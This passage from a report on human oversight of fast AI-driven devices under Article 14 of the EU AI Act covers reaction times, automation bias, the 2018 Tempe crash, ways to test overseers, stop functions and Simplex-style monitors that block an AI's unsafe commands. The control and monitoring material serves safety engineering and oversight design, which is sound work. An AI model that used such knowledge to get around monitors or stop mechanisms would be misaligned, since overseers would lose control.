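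Design can shorten most of the steps. A more sensitive detector gives an earlier alert, and so does a lower alarm limit, though the lower limit also causes more false alarms. A loud alarm is easier to notice than a light, and a clear display makes the fault easier to understand. Putting the stop button within reach lets the person act sooner, and better brakes or valves make the system respond faster. Deciding is harder to speed up when the evidence is ambiguous, although practice and clear instructions help. Design can also lengthen the time to harm, for instance by making a machine move more slowly.

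### How long people take

People react fastest when they know what is coming and have only one possible response. In laboratory tests, they typically press a button about a quarter of a second after a light comes on. Braking takes longer. In an experiment cited in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), participants who had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.24 seconds.

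Taking over from an automated car is closer to what an overseer does, because the driver has to work out what is happening before acting. Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies of these takeovers, with 4,556 participants. Almost all used driving simulators, and only five used a real car. The average takeover time across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

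A newer review of 100 articles, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), also found no agreement on a general takeover time. The examples below come from these two reviews, and the standard deviations show how much drivers differed.

| Task | Mean time (standard deviation) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Braking for a conspicuous stop sign | 0.87 s (0.24 s) | Zhang and colleagues |
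| Urgent takeover during a phone call, with a visual and audible alert | 2.11 s (1.08 s) | Liang and colleagues |
| Urgent takeover in dense traffic, younger drivers with no other task | 3.52 s (1.17 s) | Liang and colleagues |
| Non-urgent takeover while reading, older drivers | 4.33 s (1.84 s) | Liang and colleagues |
| Takeover with a 60-second countdown | 19.8 s (9.3 s) | Zhang and colleagues |

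Takeover time usually ends when the driver first deliberately moves the wheel or brake pedal, so it leaves out the car's response and does not show whether the manoeuvre worked. Martens and Zhang (2020) stress in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that the meta-analysis covered takeover time but not takeover quality.

Drivers in real cars appear to be faster. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers, with an overall average of 1.14 seconds and manufacturer averages from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The drivers were probably the manufacturers' own test drivers, who were paid to watch the road. An overseer with other duties would probably be slower.

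Measured times also depend on how much time the experiment offers. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) cites earlier meta-analyses in which each extra second of warning added about 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to the takeover time. The drivers with the 60-second countdown could presumably have acted sooner but had no reason to hurry. People may therefore be able to respond faster than a long measured time suggests. Even when measured times are short, a tight limit may be unsafe, because drivers under time pressure tend to overreact and take over less well. A provider should test people with the warning time its own system gives them.

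Some overseers get no warning. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) examines takeovers on real roads, including in cars whose drivers must monitor the automation themselves. Many of these drivers take over without a request from the car, so researchers have no signal from which to time their reactions. An overseer who gets no warning may also take much longer to notice a fault than the experiments suggest.

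The driving studies give some idea of how much design can shorten the time a person needs to intervene. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over 1.41 seconds sooner when the request came as a sound or vibration than when it was only visual, though few studies made this comparison. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they had to take over, and 1.33 seconds slower if they were holding a device. They took over 0.58 seconds sooner on average with a takeover request of any kind than with none. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, reports a much larger effect, a reduction of 64.7%. The benefit of an alert probably depends on how obvious the danger is without one.

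### Alarms in hospitals and control rooms

Hospital staff often need longer than drivers, partly because they may have to come from another room. *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* reports that video from a neonatal intensive care unit with private rooms showed nurses in the patient's room during only 35% of critical alarms.

*Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports that monitors in a Kenyan neonatal unit produced 565,413 alarms, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less. The longer alarms had a median duration of 78 seconds, and 4.2% of the audible ones lasted more than five minutes. These durations show that an alarm can sound for minutes, but they don't measure how quickly staff responded, because an alarm can also stop when the baby's oxygen level recovers by itself.

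*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that intensive-care nurses responded ineffectively to 61.1% of alarms before they received a manual on handling them, and to 53.06% afterwards. "Ineffective" included responding late, ignoring the alarm, and silencing it without looking for the cause. A timing calculation that assumes somebody always responds is therefore too optimistic.

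Control-room operators have the advantage of sitting near their instruments, but many alarms can sound at once. Kohlhepp (2005), in a thesis on human reliability in nuclear plants, reproduces estimates derived from a 1983 handbook. They put the chance that a crew fails to work out the right response at about 0.03% with one alarm, 14% with ten, and 67% with more than forty. These figures are rough, and the handbook's underlying values carry an error factor of ten. But they suggest that adding alarms can make an overseer slower or less reliable, because each new alarm competes with the others for attention.

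### Why the slowest people matter more than the average

Response times are skewed because they cannot fall below zero, while some people take several times as long as the average. If a system leaves only the average time to intervene, many people will respond too late.

The data from Zhang and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how many drivers need longer than the mean takeover time. In the studies that reported both the mean and the median, the mean was about 1.12 times the median. If the times follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, this ratio implies a standard deviation of about 0.48 on the logarithmic scale. With a mean of 2.72 seconds, about 40% of drivers would need longer than the mean, one in twenty more than about 5.4 seconds, and one in a hundred more than about 7.4 seconds. The estimate is only a guide, because it applies one standard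 deviation to very different experiments. It is consistent with an earlier review, summarised by Zhang and colleagues, according to which anything under seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver.

Conditions that slow people down also make their response times vary more. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and standard deviation of takeover times. A more confusing display could therefore delay the slowest overseers much more than the average one.

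EPRI and NRC advise analysts to plan for the slow cases. In their example, the quickest operators align a valve in 15 to 20 minutes, and all 65 crews finish within 35, so the analyst should use 35 minutes. If 40 minutes are available, an analyst who used 20 would calculate a margin of 100%, while the correct margin is only 14%. Measuring these times also matters, because Kohlhepp notes that experts' estimates of how long an action takes often prove wrong when crews try it in a simulator.

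The time available can vary as well. *Time uncertainty analysis method for level 2 human reliability analysis* (Suh, Kim and Park, 2020) treats the time required and the time available as distributions, and defines failure as the first exceeding the second. Failure is possible even when the average time available is much longer than the average time required, because a slow crew can face an unusually fast accident.

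Giving people more time to intervene helps only up to a point. Liang and colleagues propose that an automated car should predict how long its driver will need to take over and then add a buffer. They found that some extra time improves the takeover, but too much makes it worse. If a warning comes very early, the driver may see no danger and treat it as a false alarm.

### The time-reliability formula

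Analysts can turn a median and a spread into the chance that a person responds too late. Kohlhepp gives the formula used for nuclear control rooms, which researchers adjusted to fit the times of real crews in simulators. In slightly rearranged form, it is:

*P*(no response by time *t*) = 1 − Φ((ln *t* − ln *m*) / σ)

Here *m* is the median response time, σ is the spread of the logarithms of the response times, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The formula assumes a lognormal distribution, which *Uncertainty analysis for human reliability analysis with Empirical Bayes method* (Song and Kim, 2024) describes as the usual choice for the time people require. In the nuclear version, *t* covers only the mental steps, so analysts first subtract the time the physical action takes.

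Suppose, for illustration, that the median response time is 60 seconds and σ is 0.7. If 120 seconds are available, that limit is (ln 120 − ln 60) / 0.7 = 0.99 standard deviations above the median on a log scale. About 84% of a bell curve lies below that point, so about 16% of people fail to respond in time, even with twice the median time. If only 10 seconds are available, over 99% fail. The table adds a second case, in which a better alarm and display halve the median to 30 seconds.

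| Time available | Too late, median 60 s | Too late, median 30 s |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 99.5% | 94% |
| 30 s | 84% | 50% |
| 60 s | 50% | 16% |
| 120 s | 16% | 2.4% |
| 300 s | 1.1% | 0.05% |

Better design helps a great deal when the system leaves the overseer two minutes to intervene, but very little when it leaves ten seconds. With only ten seconds available, a provider could halve the overseer's response time and the overseer could still nearly always act too late.

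The formula is least reliable at the bottom of the table. It doesn't account for people who misread the instruments or have left the room, and EPRI and NRC note that it gives very low failure probabilities when plenty of time is available. They therefore pair it with a second method, which looks at causes of error such as misleading displays and skipped steps. The inputs are also uncertain outside nuclear plants, since a trained crew following written procedures may have little in common with a patient at home. The question remains open even within the nuclear industry, where the NRC has paid a national laboratory to study ways of determining the chance that operators need more time than they have.

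### Three timing situations

The time available to stop a moving machine depends on its distance from the person it might hit. Suppose a driverless warehouse truck travels at 3 metres per second towards a person, and a supervisor takes 1.5 seconds to react and press the stop button. The truck covers 4.5 metres before its brakes start to work. If it then slows by 2 metres per second every second, it needs another 2.25 metres to stop. The supervisor can protect somebody standing 20 metres ahead, but not somebody who steps out 5 metres ahead. At half the speed, the truck would need about 2.8 metres in total, and the supervisor could protect both.

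A wrong action can therefore leave an overseer in one of three situations:

- **A person can stop each action.** The supervisor of the truck has almost six seconds to press the button when the person is 20 metres away. Most attentive supervisors would manage this, though the slowest might not.
- **A person can stop only a series of actions before harm accumulates.** The chlorine controller might adjust the dose every second, far too often for an operator to check each adjustment. But if it takes a thousand wrong doses to make the water dangerous, the operator has almost 17 minutes to stop the series.
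- **One action does irreversible harm before anyone can respond.** In the robot cell, even a supervisor with a finger on the stop button would be too late if the camera system missed a person.

Where harm accumulates, the time left to intervene depends on when the first sign appears. If the chlorine alarm sounds only after 900 of the thousand wrong doses, the operator has 100 seconds left. If the time operators need to intervene has the illustrative median of 60 seconds and spread of 0.7, nearly a quarter of them would be too late. The systemic layer of oversight that Gaube and colleagues describe often uses data from days or weeks, which is too slow to catch a dangerous build-up of chlorine within 17 minutes.

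The time a product leaves its overseer to intervene can vary. For the truck, it depends on where the person is standing, and for the chlorine controller, it would be shorter if a fault opened the dosing valve fully. A provider therefore has to compare the time needed with the time available for each way the system can fail, rather than once for the whole product.

Computing speed alone does not determine how much time the operator has to intervene. The chlorine controller could recalculate its output a thousand times a second and still leave the operator 17 minutes, as long as the pump delivers chlorine no faster. A system that spends ten minutes calculating whether to open a floodgate could leave no time at all, if the operator learns of the decision only when the water comes through. If the system displayed the planned opening at the start of those ten minutes, the operator would have time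 to cancel it. Computing speed becomes decisive only when each output takes effect at once and the effects add up just as fast. For example, if the pump could deliver all thousand doses within a second, the slow build-up of chlorine would become a single irreversible event.

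## How well people oversee AI when they have enough time

An operator could have 17 minutes to stop a faulty chlorine controller and still let the water become dangerous. Even with enough time, overseers can fail in three main ways. They may not notice that anything is wrong. They may look at a wrong output and accept it, often because of automation bias. Or they may override a correct output and cause a harm that the system would have avoided.

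An overseer who is taught to distrust the system will probably accept fewer wrong outputs, but will also override more correct ones.

### Not noticing

People are bad at watching for things that rarely happen. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a clock-like dial for occasional double jumps of the pointer, and they missed more jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

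Reliable automation adds to the problem, because an overseer who has never seen the system fail has little reason to keep checking it. Because of this effect, called automation complacency, improving a system can make its overseer less likely to catch the remaining failures.

Alarms mean overseers don't have to watch constantly, but they can cause alarm fatigue, in which people respond slowly or not at all because most alarms turn out not to matter. Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if faults are rare. Suppose one check in 1,000 involves a fault, and the alarm sounds in 99% of checks with a fault and 1% of checks without one. In 100,000 checks, it would sound about 99 times when there was a fault and 999 times when there was none, so about ten in eleven alarms would be false.

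### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, described the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

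| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 s | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | The system detects the pedestrian, but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 s | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver would normally have the pedestrian in view |
| 1.2 s | The system determines that a collision is imminent, but does not brake |
| About 1 s | The operator looks up |
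| 0.02 s | The operator starts to steer away |

The system kept changing its classification of Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle, and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it never predicted her path. Uber had also programmed it to delay hard braking for one second after detecting an emergency, in case of a false alarm. If full braking could no longer prevent the crash after that second, the system would not use it to soften the impact. Uber relied on the operator instead.

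The operator had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show. On an earlier pass on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The investigators described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency and found that Uber had done little to prevent it. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggested that this braking might have prevented the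 crash or made it less severe.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The agency leaves legal blame to prosecutors and the courts. Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, but in 2020 they charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a messaging app that Uber's employees used, Fox News reports. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to The Independent.

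The "liability sponge" that Fink warns about resembles what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, an operator with little control over an automated system takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

The term fits Tempe only in part. Vasquez had some control, since she could have watched the road and braked, and Uber banned phone use while driving. But she had no say in the delayed braking, the disabled Volvo system or the removal of the second operator. After the crash, Uber reversed all three decisions, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, and installed cameras that alert an operator who looks away for several seconds. So the company had much more power than Vasquez to prevent this kind of crash. A clearer example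 would be a hospital blaming a nurse for a device that acts within milliseconds.

### Accepting wrong outputs

Attention alone does not prevent automation bias. Wrong advice from an AI affects radiologists' judgement even though they look directly at the mammogram and have time to examine it.

In the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for breast imaging, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which built trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For moderately experienced radiologists the figures were 81.3% and 24.8%, and for very experienced ones 82.3% and 45.5%.

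These differences overstate the harm from wrong advice. They compare how radiologists did with wrong advice to how they did with correct advice, not to how they did alone, so some of the gap comes from the help that correct advice gave. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated and wrong unusually often.

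A July 2026 study addresses two of these problems because it used a commercial AI tool and had the same people read the same cases without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers examined 60 cases, first alone and then, six weeks later, with the AI. When the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39%. Inexperience is unlikely to explain the drop, since the readers had a median of 14 years' experience, according to *Automation bias in action*, an abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues on what appears to be the same work.

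Eye-tracking showed that the readers looked slightly less intently at the cancers the AI had missed, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. This difference seems too small to explain the large drop in sensitivity, so many readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it. But when the AI raised a false alarm, the readers correctly judged that there was no cancer more often than they had alone, with specificity rising from 21% to 39%.

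False alarms can still mislead less experienced people. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study with nine readers and 20 brain scans, the AI marked some harmless structures as possible aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these cases as unremarkable without the AI, but 23% with it. Very experienced readers' ratings did not change.

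How well people catch an AI's errors seems to depend on how the system presents its advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 experiment in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's rating first, they followed 36.1% of the altered ones. With heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI, they followed 17.8%. The heatmaps came in the last of three rounds, so practice may account for some of the improvement, and six readers is a small sample. Rating the images themselves before seeing the AI's rating did not protect the radiologists much, since they changed a correct first judgement to match a wrong rating in 33.9% of cases.

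These experiments suggest that awareness of automation bias, which Article 14(4)(b) calls for, is a weak safeguard by itself. A provider would do better to measure how often overseers accept wrong outputs, and to change the interface if they do so too often.

### Overriding correct outputs

People also reject good advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance, because the radiologists gave them too little weight. A person who cannot tell when the system is right can both discount correct advice, as these radiologists did, and follow wrong advice, as the mammography readers did.

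The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, found both problems in a large experiment on discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024) recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or loan. One group worked alone. Another had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned the third group that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

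Participants followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, so the warning made no measurable difference. Neither system influenced individual choices much. When the AI clearly preferred one applicant, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. They earned no more than the group without AI, although most would have earned significantly more by following either system every time.

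The advice still changed who was selected. Participants working alone favoured women, those with the fair AI showed no gender preference, and those with the generic AI favoured men. The fair AI did not remove bias by nationality. Participants overrode it partly to suit their own preferences, which influenced their choices as much with an AI as without one. In its summary of the study, the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

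This was a game with small payments, so real recruiters might behave differently. Whether an output is "correct" can also depend on the standard applied. The generic AI predicted applicants' performance more accurately than the fair one (about 91% against 85%), so a participant who overrode it to avoid discrimination could be making a mistake in terms of accuracy while still serving the AI Act's purpose.

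### When a person improves on the AI

Whether oversight helps on balance depends on how many errors the overseer corrects and how many they introduce. If there are only two possible answers, the overseer changes the system's accuracy by:

*(share of outputs that are wrong × share of these corrected) − (share of outputs that are right × share of these overridden)*

Suppose an overseer catches half of a system's errors. The more accurate the system is, the fewer correct outputs the overseer can override before doing more harm than good.

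| Accuracy of the AI alone | Correct outputs the overseer can override before accuracy falls |
|---|---|
| 73% | 18% |
| 95% | 2.6% |
| 99% | 0.5% |

Experiments show a similar pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results; 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

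People and AI together did better than either alone when the person was better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person gave worse results than using the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In one experiment, people classified bird pictures correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI.

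The overall loss seems to persist with newer AI systems, although *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that it disappears if one counts only the studies from 2022 and 2023. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's October 2026 update, in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 results, because most studies did not test the AI by itself. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only a small sample.

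Neither analysis covers oversight as Article 14 describes it. In most of the earlier experiments, people made every final decision with an AI's advice, whereas an overseer might intervene only once a month. Average accuracy also counts all errors equally. If missing a dangerous error is ten times as bad as a needless override, the overseer of the 95% accurate system in the table could override about a quarter of its correct outputs before doing more harm than good.

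The results are still a reason for caution with fast devices. Companies usually automate a fast task because the machine does it better than a person could, and human involvement reduced performance most in that situation. An overseer who second-guesses a controller's ordinary outputs will probably make its performance worse. Overseers are more likely to help when they have information the system lacks, such as that a sensor has come loose or that a patient is about to exercise. The 2026 update offers some support for this. It found that combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, although it describes that finding as exploratory.

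### Does requiring oversight do more harm than good?

In a 2022 paper on government algorithms, the legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green drew a harsher conclusion from the earlier evidence. He argued that oversight policies rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. As a result, he argued, the policies fail to protect people, make flawed systems look acceptable, and let public agencies shift responsibility to the person overseeing the system.

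Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare loose talk of a "human in the loop" to greenwashing. As an example of how law can encourage such talk, they cite the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which the Commission has since withdrawn. The proposal left out systems in which a human played a role, so companies had a reason to say their systems had a human in the loop without explaining what that person did.

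One reply is that oversight fails when organisations do it badly. Gaube and colleagues define oversight as a deliberate activity, for which an organisation has to designate particular people, train them, and give them time and clear responsibilities. The Tempe operator had training and a clear task, but nobody checked whether she was doing it. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study asked for better guidance on when to override the AI, and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right, without which an overseer can repeat the same mistake for years.

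The heatmap experiment suggests that better interfaces can also help considerably. According to the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch recommends showing users how confident the system is, teaching them how it reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Accountability may make a radiologist with plenty of time more careful, but it would only create a moral crumple zone by blaming someone who could not have prevented the harm.

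Some evidence suggests that human oversight can work. An article in The Parliament Magazine cites people who took over from self-driving cars in time and child-welfare workers who corrected an algorithm's mistakes. But the same article describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

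Better training and interfaces do not resolve Green's second criticism, that a nominal overseer protects an organisation from criticism. Green proposed institutional oversight instead. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to justify it and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and evidence. Gaudeul and colleagues similarly recommend regular monitoring of the final decisions, including overrides, so that nobody relies on the individual overseer alone.

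The AI Act partly answers Green's criticism, since it does not let oversight excuse a flawed product. But Article 14 does not expressly require anyone to test overseers, and many providers of listed high-risk systems assess their own compliance. If authorities accept a name on a staff schedule as proof of oversight, Green's criticism will apply to the Act too. The criticism would be much weaker if authorities asked for measurements of how well overseers perform.

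### How to test an overseer

The experiments above already contain most of a method. A provider could adapt it as follows:

1. List the ways the system can fail, and choose realistic examples of each.
2. Recruit people like the future overseers, with the training and other duties they will have in practice.
3. Mix the failures with correct outputs, without telling participants which are which. For a physical device, use a simulator, so that no wrong action reaches a patient or machine.
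4. Record how many failures each person detects, how long they take, and whether their response would have prevented the harm.
5. Record how many correct outputs they override.
6. Repeat the test without the AI's advice where possible, to see which mistakes the advice caused.

The fifth step prevents a misleading result, because someone who presses the stop button every time would detect every failure. The sixth separates automation bias from ordinary error. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation study with radiology residents, counts a response as automation bias if it matches the AI's incorrect suggestion. This rule is practical, but it can include mistakes the residents would have made without any advice.

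Small tests provide little evidence of how reliably an overseer catches errors. If an overseer catches all 12 seeded errors, the number used in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, we can be 95% confident only that their true detection rate is above 78%. To show a rate of at least 90% at the same confidence level, they would have to catch 29 out of 29, and to show 99%, 299 out of 299. Pooling results from several overseers makes these numbers easier to reach but can hide one who performs badly.

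A realistic frequency of errors is harder to reproduce in a test. Researchers often make 30% of the outputs wrong so that they can collect enough data in a few hours. A real device might fail once a year, and people are worse at detecting rare failures, so a test full of errors could make overseers look more vigilant than they are. One solution is to insert occasional fake failures into normal work. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. A hospital or grid operator could do the same with simulated alarms, provided that confusing a drill with a real emergency could not put anyone at risk.

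*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* gives several reasons why no single pass mark would suit every system. Some risks have no agreed correct answer to test against. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that a system cannot satisfy all at once. Concepts such as awareness of automation bias are hard to measure. The skills an overseer needs also vary, from sustained vigilance in a vehicle to ethical judgement in recruitment, so a result from one setting may not apply in another. It is also unclear how often to repeat a test after a software update or a change of staff.

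The paper also warns that without a concrete standard, a provider could defend almost any arrangement as the best possible. It suggests starting with a checklist and adding experiments where the checklist leaves doubt. A checklist alone will leave doubt about a fast physical device, because it cannot show whether anyone would press the stop button in time.

Fast devices mostly avoid the first of these difficulties, since engineers can usually tell whether a dose was too high or a breaker should have stayed closed. The acceptable detection rate still depends on how often the device fails and how much harm each missed failure causes. A 90% detection rate might be high enough for a pump that occasionally gives slightly too much insulin, but far too low for one that could give a fatal dose. A provider therefore has to justify its own threshold in the product's risk file, and should set it before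 seeing the results.

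## Stop functions and limits built into the system

An overseer who spots a fault needs a working control to act on it. Article 14(4) mentions five ways an overseer might respond, and each needs different engineering. The Act does not define the terms for these responses, so the table uses their ordinary meanings.

| Action | What the overseer does | What the provider has to build |
|---|---|---|
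| Disregard | Ignores an output | A gap between output and effect, so that nothing happens unless a person acts |
| Override | Replaces the output with a different command | A command path that takes priority over the AI, and time to use it |
| Reverse | Undoes an output that has already taken effect | A record of the earlier state and a way back to it |
| Intervene | Changes how the system runs, for instance by switching its mode | Controls that work while the system is running |
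| Stop | Ends the operation | A stop that works even if the AI software has frozen, and a safe state to stop in |

An overseer cannot disregard an output that a device acts on directly, and has no time to override one that the device acts on within milliseconds. Reversing the action is sometimes possible, as when an operator reconnects a street that lost power by mistake, but nobody can take back an injected drug. With very fast devices, the overseer can often only intervene or stop the device.

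### Stopping in a safe state

Machine builders classify stops by what happens to the power. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises the three categories in IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines:

- Category 0 cuts the power immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

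A category 0 stop is the simplest, but a heavy saw blade may keep spinning after the power is cut. In a category 1 stop, the motor can brake the blade before losing power. According to ABB's *Safety manual for robot*, the emergency-stop input on its industrial robots triggers only these two categories. An engineering article also titled *Stop Categories* reports that international standards rule out category 2 for emergency stops, although a Canadian standard allows it. Category 2 leaves the power on, so the machine can hurt someone if it moves again. But the article recommends category 2 for normal stops if part of the machine needs power to stay safe, such as an electromagnet that would drop a steel plate if the power failed.

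Cutting the power is a good default only if the machine is harmless without it. According to guidance on the European Commission's website, an emergency stop should end a machine's hazardous functions as quickly as possible without creating further risks. Article 14(4)(e) applies the same idea to AI by requiring a stop procedure that lets the system halt "in a safe state".

The phrase matters most for products that people depend on continuously. A ventilator that switches off leaves the patient without air. If an AI system adjusts the breathing support, a safer stop would switch off the AI, sound an alarm and continue with a fixed breathing pattern chosen by a clinician. An electricity network could return to conventional control and keep supplying its customers. Fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021)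 describes fixed-wing aircraft that fall back to circling in a safe area, and spacecraft that fall back to a safe orbit.

Such a state may be safe only for a limited time. The circling aircraft will run out of fuel, and the fixed breathing pattern may stop suiting the patient. A provider therefore has to tell the overseer how long the fallback remains safe and what to do next.

Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems*, a supplier's guide, explains that machine safety treats emergency stops as a "complementary protective measure" and not as a primary way to reduce risk. A provider who relied mainly on a stop button to control a fast AI system would go against this practice.

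### Caps and independent hardware

The simplest built-in limit is a cap. For a drug pump, it can be a single line of logic:

*delivered dose* = min(*requested dose*, *maximum dose*)

The cap works as fast as the pump does, and its designer does not need to know why the AI might request too much.

A cap on speed can also give people more time to intervene. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, advises limiting a robot to 250 millimetres per second while a worker programs it from within its reach. An arm moving at that speed travels about 22 centimetres in 0.87 seconds, the time drivers took on average to brake for a stop sign. At 2 metres per second, it would travel 1.7 metres. A cap on force instead makes the collision less harmful if nobody stops the arm.

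Caps on single actions do not limit their total effect. A faulty chlorine controller could make water dangerous with a thousand doses that are each below the maximum, so it also needs a cap on the total over an hour or a day. Fixed caps also do not adjust to circumstances. An insulin dose that is safe after a meal may be dangerous during the night, but a cap low enough for the night could make the pump useless at mealtimes.

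If a limit runs in the same software as the AI, one crash or faulty update can disable both. Running the limit on independent hardware avoids this. OSHA's guidance includes mechanical as well as software limits on a robot's movement, and warns that a faulty component can still cause unexpected movement in a robot with safety functions. A steel end stop would block the arm even if all the software failed. *S3A* (2012) describes a more flexible arrangement that puts the protective logic on a separate chip, partly so that malware in the main controller cannot disable it. The two chips also need separate sensors, because if they share a broken one, both will act on the same wrong reading.

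### Handing control to a simpler controller

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter lost consciousness during a tight turn over Arizona. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, according to Hobbs and colleagues. An instructor in another aircraft saw the dive and radioed the student three times to recover, but could not control the student's plane. At about the third call, an automatic system rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

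The system, called Auto GCAS, took over from a person, but the same method can take over from an AI. One common version, the Simplex architecture, combines a capable controller that nobody can fully verify with a simpler fallback controller and a monitor that switches control between them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

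The monitor has to act before the system becomes dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. The monitor therefore has to keep the system in *recoverable* states, from which the fallback can still keep it safe. At every check, the following happens:

1. The monitor reads the system's current state and the AI's latest command.
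2. It predicts the state at the next check if the device carries out the command.
3. If the predicted state is recoverable, the monitor lets the command through.
4. If not, it blocks the command and the fallback takes over, while the current state is still recoverable.
5. The fallback stays in control until the system meets a condition for returning to the AI.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common shortcut for the prediction. The designer shrinks the recoverable region by a safety margin based on how fast the state can change and the time between checks. The monitor switches as soon as the system leaves the smaller region.

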